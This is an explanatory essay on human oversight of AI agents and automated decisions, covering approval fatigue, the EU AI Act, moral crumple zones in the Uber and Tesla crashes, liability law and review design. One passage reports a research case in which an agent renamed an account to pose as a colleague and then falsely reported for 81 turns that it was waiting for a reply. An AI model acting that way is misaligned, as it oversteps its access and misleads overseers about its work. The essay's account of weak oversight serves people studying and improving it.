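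The simplest way to supervise an agent is the approval prompt, which pauses the agent before an action until the user allows or refuses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, Claude Code originally needed the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. If the benefits agent takes 30 actions per claim and the officer still handles 80 claims a day, she will see 2,400 prompts, which leaves 12 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

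Even if she reads them all, a series of actions that each look harmless can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose that at step 3 the agent opens the tax record of someone else with the same name. Every later step may make sense but rely on the wrong person's income.

Agents also have more chances to make errors in longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. If nothing corrects its mistakes, its chance of getting the whole task right falls below half at 69 steps. This is only a baseline, because real agents sometimes recover and their errors are not independent.

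Wang and colleagues also had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs from public collections. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and its surfacing was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so an overseer who read that far could in principle have noticed it. The collections contain only failed runs, so they do not measure how often agents fail.

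### What "override" and "stop" could mean

Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires both an override and a safe halt. If nobody has acted on a score yet, overriding it leaves nothing to undo. With an agent, the officer can refuse an action beforehand, but afterwards she can only try to undo it, and some actions, such as sending an email to an employer, can't be undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or gets involved after the change that matters.

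Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows the limits of a stop button. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for some information. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", messaged somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Stopping the agent would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

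Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the benefits agent closes an applicant's old payment before setting up the new one, an officer who stops it between these steps leaves the applicant without money. If she restarts it carelessly, it may pay twice. A "safe halt" is most sensibly read as requiring the provider to arrange the steps so that an interruption does no damage, or to supply a way to repair the damage.

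An overseer also has to be there in time to intervene. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch of work was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, nearly double the figure three months earlier. A short task may be over before the overseer has understood it, and she is unlikely to sit and watch a long one.

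### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces more than a person can follow, so she starts approving its work out of habit. She also gradually loses the skill to judge the work because she no longer does it herself.

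Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate models partly on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, later models may learn to write confident reports that are easy to skim, which would make users even less careful. This is a hypothesis, and they do not show that it has happened.

The evidence for the rest of the argument varies a good deal in quality.

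#### Too much to follow

Most of what is known about volume comes from developers' accounts of themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers and all three researchers worked at Microsoft, and Passi is also an author of the argument that the interviews support.

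The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed its code afterwards, many used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the code for anything odd. When they lacked the knowledge to judge the code, they trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, while another insisted on reading every line. These interviews show how developers think they work, but don't measure how many errors they miss. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them.

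People also miss errors in very short pieces of work, so volume cannot be the whole explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to complete six programming tasks, each a single function. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functionality.

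Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the compulsory check, so an inspector who looked only for signs of activity would nearly always have found an engaged reviewer. But much of what participants did could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 attempts, and in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

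Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. If careful review takes almost twice as long, the volume of work becomes a problem again once there is a queue. The 39% figure should not be generalized to other work, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

#### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who see many approval prompts stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users have ample opportunity to develop it, since Anthropic says they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts. Like a low override rate, this is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

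Anthropic's experiment is more informative. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

This result measures behaviour, so it is much stronger evidence than the interviews, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not risking their own code. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people, and those who had clicked through fifty prompts may have been hasty from the start. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than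 half of them.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about a kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

#### Fading skill

The claim about skill has the least support. Mitchell and colleagues rely on the Polish colonoscopy study, an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and first-person accounts. None of these sources tracks people over months or years as they supervise agents, and brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence about the ability to review someone else's work.

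Dissanayake and colleagues show that programming skill matters. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Oversight will therefore suffer if supervising agents erodes programming skill, but nobody has yet shown that supervising agents has this effect.

There is some evidence, however, that people can get better at overseeing an agent while doing it. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They may have learned what to look for, or just begun to suspect a trap. The claim that oversight degrades the overseer is fairly well supported for a long session of clicking "approve", but it is still a guess when applied to a whole career.

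### Limits, samples and the steps that matter

Supporters of agents reply that nobody needs to approve every action. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that its experienced users have moved towards this. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

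This is encouraging, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. Software is also unusually easy to test, as Anthropic acknowledges, whereas a benefits officer cannot check a decision to refuse benefits by running it like code.

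Overseers can also act before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who listed things the agent must never do, such as deleting certain files, and worked out a plan with it before it began. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people think harder about plans than about single actions, though a user may also reject a sound plan because she wants something else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a deliberate design choice, separate from how capable an agent is. Many organisations already choose cautiously. In a survey of 86 deployed systems that Wang and colleagues cite, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

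The benefits agency could let its agent search records and draft letters freely, but require the officer's approval before it refuses, reduces or stops a payment. She would see at most one prompt per claim. Reserving her attention for these decisions looks feasible, because only 0.8% of the agent actions in a large sample of Anthropic's business traffic appeared irreversible, by Claude's own estimate.

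However, she is then back to judging a single recommendation, and the agent has now also gathered the evidence for it. Opening the wrong tax record at step 3 would not have looked consequential, so no rule would have sent it to her. The refusal at step 28 may be consistent with everything in the file, so she needs to check the facts on which it depends, such as whether the date of birth on the tax record is the applicant's. Reading a sample of complete runs would help the agency discover that the agent confuses people with the same name, but only after some of them had lost money.

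### Would the law accept this?

Article 14 does not require a prompt for every action, and its duties are proportionate to the system's risks and context. A combination of firm limits, approval before refusals and regular audits could therefore comply, provided that it lets people detect problems and intervene in time. Limits alone would be harder to defend, because the article requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, and a list of forbidden actions written in advance does not give them that ability. Without Commission guidelines on this point, an agency that relies on this reading is taking a risk.

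Sampling raises a different problem under the GDPR. If the officer reviews one refusal in ten before it takes effect, the agent makes the other nine alone. Those nine are solely automated decisions, and reviewing the tenth well does not help the other applicants.

Article 14 may not apply to an agent, depending on the agent's intended purpose as the provider describes it in its instructions and marketing. Nearly all the evidence on how people supervise agents concerns programming, which is not among the high-risk purposes in Annex III, so the article does not cover an ordinary coding agent. A company that sells an agent for deciding who is eligible for public benefits, which is a listed purpose, must meet the high-risk requirements, but it probably would not have to if it sold the same agent for office work.

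If the agency uses the office agent to decide claims, Article 25 of the Act treats the agency as the provider, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The agency would then have to ensure that people can effectively oversee a system that a company designed and may alter at any time. Responsibility is less clear when a vendor advertises an agent for any task, because the vendor arguably intended it to be used for deciding benefits claims, among other things. An officer with a long queue might also start asking the office agent which claims to refuse without the agency knowing.

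## The moral crumple zone

If the benefits agency's software confuses two people with the same name and the officer approves the refusal, the log records her approval. The developer who wrote the matching rule and the manager who set her quota are harder to find. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash so that it absorbs the force and protects the driver. The human operator closest to the failure takes the blame, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology and the people who built it and chose to use it.

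### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by a reading from another tank, switched off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and newspapers blamed human error.

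Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped at very steep angles and restarted whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action set off the alarm. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

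Elish also describes how certification can produce this result. US regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed. An AI provider could use Article 14 of the AI Act in the same way, by supplying an override button and blaming the human overseer for not pressing it.

Elish relies on a few famous accidents, and mostly on how the press covered them. Official investigators did discuss design and management in both cases. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Crumple zones therefore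 seem most likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which somebody was visibly in a position to act.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

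| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Registered an imminent collision and held back the brakes for one second | Was looking down, and looked up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown | Was looking at the road |
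| 0.02 | Was still heading for Herzberg | Began to steer away |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although the company's test operators routinely encountered them. Uber intended the one-second delay to prevent braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, the system did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if hard braking could prevent a crash, not if it could only make one less severe.

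Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The NTSB concluded that she was watching her personal phone. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

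The board also severely criticized Uber, which had no safety division or formal safety plan. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, who then had to log unusual events as well as watch the road. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's.

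The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board does not assign legal blame, but someone who reads only the probable cause will see only the operator's failure.

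*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, recounts that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash had been only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

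### Negligence, crumple zones and responsibility gaps

Vasquez fits Elish's concept imperfectly, because she could probably have prevented the death by doing her job. It helps to separate three situations that people tend to run together when an overseen system does harm. At the benefits agency, they would look like this:

- **Ordinary negligence.** The officer has enough time and the right records, but approves a wrong refusal while watching television. She is to blame.
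- **A moral crumple zone.** The officer reads carefully, but she has three minutes per case and a summary that hides the mistake. Her manager or the vendor could have prevented the error, but she gets the blame.
- **A responsibility gap.** The vendor and the agency tested the system properly and gave the officer time to check it, and it still failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Nobody can fairly be blamed.

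The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns from experience can fully predict or control what it will do, so it may be unjust to hold either responsible. Elish argues that people dislike such gaps and tend to blame whoever is closest.

A victim of a real gap needs compensation that does not depend on proving fault, whereas a crumple zone calls for investigating the people who designed the system and the operator's job. Real gaps may be rarer than they seem. Uber could not have predicted the exact sequence in which its software misclassified Herzberg, but it knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks.

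The Tempe crash was a case of negligence that also became a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was careless, and it was fair to hold her responsible for that. But she was the only one to face criminal charges, even though Uber could have foreseen that some operators would be careless, and it controlled the brakes, the size of the crew and the cameras.

### An argument against mandatory oversight

Critics use the crumple zone to argue that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green makes a version of this argument when he warns that such policies let vendors and agencies push accountability onto junior staff. Set out in steps, it runs:

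1. The overseer cannot reliably prevent the harm.
2. The law or the public regards the overseer as the safeguard.
3. When harm occurs, people therefore blame the overseer.
4. The companies behind the system then have less reason to fix it.
5. Requiring oversight can therefore be unfair to overseers and leave the public less safe.

The experiments on deference support the first premise in many settings, but Allegheny's call workers and the clinicians reading knee scans corrected a good share of errors. Even where overseers do badly on average, blame depends on what one person could have done on one occasion. The NTSB could therefore consistently find that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and that an attentive driver could probably have saved Herzberg. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and a company that asks hundreds of people to watch a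 car drive itself should expect some of them to stop watching. That is a good reason to blame the company for relying on them, but it does not excuse every driver who stops watching.

The second premise holds in some fields more than in others. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this even though software does most of the flying. She also quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015 that Tesla's new steering software was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that drivers could not abdicate responsibility. By contrast, the AI Act relies on overseers to prevent harm but places the legal duties on companies and other organisations.

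### Whom people blame

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues tested the third premise in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They asked people to assign blame in hypothetical cases where a car had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

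Most oversight failures are of the second kind, in which the system makes an error and the person misses it. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could therefore be a mistake. But their participants read only short descriptions, whereas a jury might hear weeks of evidence about what a company knew and come to blame it.

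A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, studied how mock jurors judge an overseer who disagrees with an AI system. The jurors read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with about half when the AI had missed it too. The difference was smaller for cancer. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong could weaken the effect.

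The jurors had some reason to be harsher, because an AI finding prompts a radiologist to look again. But if the system raises many false alarms, she has to dismiss most of them, and a jury will hear only about the one that was real. A radiologist who worries about this may accept findings she thinks are wrong and send healthy patients for further tests. The experiment does not show how jurors would divide blame between her and the software's maker, because the patient was suing only the radiologist.

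### The Tesla verdict

A Florida jury had to divide the blame for a crash in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone, and as he bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

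Tesla said McGee was solely to blame. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had made drivers inattentive by exaggerating what Autopilot could do, and that the system was defective because it failed to recognise the parked vehicle and brake. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

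When the trial began, Autopilot had been implicated in more than a dozen US deaths, but no court had made a significant finding of liability against Tesla in a litigated case, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the verdict, the first from a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, requires Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash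 verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Business groups also object that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

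The jurors held the maker partly responsible even though the driver admitted he was distracted, so an overseer's obvious carelessness does not always protect the company from liability. But they put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, much as Awad's experiment would suggest. This is a single verdict, and the appeals court may overturn it.

### Does blaming the overseer weaken the maker's incentive?

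The fourth premise has the least direct evidence, though its economic logic is simple. Suppose a software fault will cause ten crashes that each do $1 million of harm, and fixing it would cost $5 million. A maker that has to pay for all the harm saves money by fixing the fault. If juries put two-thirds of the blame on drivers, the maker expects to pay only about $3.3 million, so leaving the fault alone is cheaper.

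Punitive damages can reverse this. With the punitive award, Tesla owes nearly twice the total losses of about $129 million. Under the attorneys general's fallback proposal, it would still owe about $170 million. If the appeals court struck out the punitive damages altogether, Tesla would owe only $42.6 million in compensation, a third of the losses, and most of the cost would be left with the driver.

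Employers also have a financial reason to care about their overseers' mistakes, because in most legal systems they have to pay for harm that their staff carelessly cause at work. A hospital therefore cannot avoid liability by blaming a radiologist who carelessly misses a cancer, which gives it a reason to demand better software. The software vendor is less likely to have to pay if the patient's lawyers pursue only the hospital.

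Uber's behaviour after Tempe is some evidence against the premise. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that warned inattentive operators immediately. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and changed its own software so that, in a simulation of the crash, the car braked more than four seconds earlier and missed Herzberg. But Arizona had suspended Uber's tests, and federal investigators were examining the company. Uber made these changes almost two years before prosecutors charged Vasquez, so they do not show how it would have behaved if everyone had immediately blamed her and stopped scrutinising the company.

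### What European law changes

The AI Act puts duties on providers and deployers but none on the individual overseer, so regulators cannot fine the supermarket's recruiter under the Act for missing a good applicant. The exception is a self-employed person, such as a doctor with her own practice, who may be both overseer and deployer.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive does more for victims. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. Bauer notes that it also provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, for instance when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

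The Directive also bars a maker from paying a victim less because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective scanning tool misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient can claim the full loss from the tool's maker, even if the radiologist should have noticed the tumour. National law may still allow the maker to recover part of the money from the hospital. In Florida, by contrast, McGee's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed.

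A maker could reply that its tool was not defective, because the instructions told doctors to check every scan. Courts must consider the instructions, but also how people can be expected to use the product, and a busy doctor will foreseeably miss things. It is not yet clear how much a duty to check will help makers.

The Directive's larger limitation is that it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The applicant whose benefits the agency wrongly refused cannot claim under it, and neither can the job applicant whom the CV tool ranked 250th.

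A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of these people. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned.

The proposal's withdrawal was not entirely a loss for overseers. It excluded harm caused when an AI system merely advised a person who then acted, on the reasoning that a claimant could trace such harm to the person. Wilson and colleagues note that this exclusion would have rewarded companies for describing a system as having a "human in the loop". The exclusion would also have made claims easiest where no human was involved, and left victims of overseen systems to sue the overseer or her employer under the ordinary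 rules.

These laws make it harder for companies to avoid paying for physical harm, but they do not determine what happens to the overseer at work. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers from punishment for doing their job. That clearly covers someone who overrides the software, but it is less clear that it covers someone who approves its mistake. Elsewhere, the overseer's protection depends on national law. Germany's constitution makes the state liable for its officials' wrongful acts and lets it recover the money from them only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A German benefits officer who missed an error in an overloaded queue should not have to pay for it, but she could still get a bad appraisal.

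Workplace discipline can make an overseer a moral crumple zone even without an accident or lawsuit. According to the NTSB, Uber found between April 2017 and February 2018 that 18 of its test operators had broken the rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. During the same period, it removed the second person from the cars. Uber checked infrequently, so finding 18 violations should have made it consider whether the job itself was part of the problem, as well as the operators.

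## Training, explanations and other ways to improve review

It is fair to blame an overseer for a machine's mistake only if she could have prevented it, and an overseer who could not have prevented it was never much of a safeguard. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, build a definition on this connection. They argue that an overseer is effective if she meets four conditions:

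- Causal power: she can change the system's output or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work does not count.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job too dull to hold anyone's attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and weighs it properly against other interests.

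In their view, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An employer who provides those conditions therefore gets a better safeguard and makes it fairer to blame the overseer when she fails.

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan because it has counted a debt that the applicant repaid last year. A loan officer must confirm or change the recommendation, and she has a quota of 120 applications a day. If she can only send her doubts to an inbox that nobody reads, spotting the mistake makes no difference. If she can overrule the software but sees only a score, she cannot know about the repayment. If the repayment is on her screen but this is her 110th application of the day, she may be too tired to notice it. And if she notices it but would miss her quota by looking into it, she may let the refusal stand.

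The quota contributes to three of these failures, because it leaves her less time to find the facts, tires her, and gives her a reason not to look. A better screen would fix only one of them. This also makes the evidence on remedies harder to interpret, because an experiment that changes one condition may show no benefit if another is still missing.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, because the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. Their list is therefore more useful for working out why oversight is failing than for proving that it works.

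### Warnings and training

Warning people about automation bias is the easiest remedy, but the evidence so far suggests it is not enough. In the knee-scan study, wrong advice still misled clinicians even though the researchers had warned them. It also misled the doctors in Pakistan, who had trained in using AI. Neither study had a comparison group without this preparation, so the warning and training may have helped somewhat.

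Practice with a system's actual mistakes looks more promising, because it gives people something specific to look for. The EDPS cites a process-control experiment in which showing people failures during training reduced automation bias. The programmers who fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed may have benefited in the same way. But people who see a system fail can lose too much confidence in it, so the practice cases should include plenty of correct outputs.

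Training that makes people harder to mislead may not make them better at accepting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer and could change it after seeing advice. When the advice contradicted their first answer, the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were still reluctant to follow correct advice. The study did not test the effect of training directly, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

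### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing, even though it is supposed to expose the flawed reasoning behind it. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation.

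*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) gives the best account of when explanations work. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. The explanation "Refused because of existing debts" does not help the loan officer, because she would still have to find out whether the debts exist. A link to the bank statement that records the final repayment would let her check in seconds.

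Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to corroborate. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and found that explanations designed to help people check the output, self-critiques, and first-person statements of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced overreliance on generative AI.

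The evidence on numerical confidence scores is less encouraging. In a 2021 experiment on food choices, people who saw how confident the AI was did no better than people who saw only its explanation. The loan officer can use a score to decide which applications deserve more time, but not to find out what is wrong with them.

### Judging before seeing the advice

In that experiment, Buçinca and colleagues mainly tested "cognitive forcing", which means designs that make people think before they accept advice (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021). Online participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.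 The researchers pooled these three forcing designs and analysed 199 participants in all.

| What participants saw | Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | Correct ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion and explanation after a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people caught, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because forcing also made people do worse when the AI was right. The percentages imply that people with a forcing step chose correctly about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing is therefore worthwhile only where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

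Later studies with harder tasks had worse results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the heart-sound trial, the group that judged first did worse than the other group once the AI was always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first might still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, but they did not test this.

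One reason may be that people can check bad advice against a plain fact in a photo of a meal, as they can with the records in Allegheny County, but not in a heart sound. The participants in the food experiment were also crowd workers earning $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and a forcing step may have made some of them look properly for the first time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies that showed no automation bias, all of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Professionals who already examine each case have less to gain from a design that makes them do so.

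The loan officer should probably judge first only when she has evidence of her own. Even then, she may stick to her first answer, as the Colorado child welfare teams usually did.

### Time, targets and practice

There is little experimental evidence that giving overseers more time improves their review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as inconsistent, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The experiments mostly concern seconds or minutes within one session, so they provide little evidence about a loan officer who has worked through a full queue every day for a year.

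Some workloads are plainly too heavy for reviewers to do more than superficial checks. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong.

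Extra time will not help if the employer rewards people for not using it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with their tax records and sent debt notices when they did not match. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets were based on the number of notices issued. The loan officer therefore needs a lower quota, or none, as well as a protected hour for difficult cases.

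Employers can also make it easier to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the loan officer has to justify only her overrides, as caseworkers did in Poland's job centres, agreeing with the system takes her less time than disagreeing. The bank could remove that difference by requiring a short reason for every decision or for none.

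Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work to counter skill loss and fatigue. These are proposals rather than trial results. The case for unaided practice is the strongest because it directly addresses the decline that the Polish colonoscopy study appeared to find, but nobody yet knows how much practice is enough.

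### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A different approach is to divide cases between the AI and clinicians. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a proposal for doing this in radiology by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. His team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Combining the two worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice from the AI made readings worse. Rajpurkar suggests that AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

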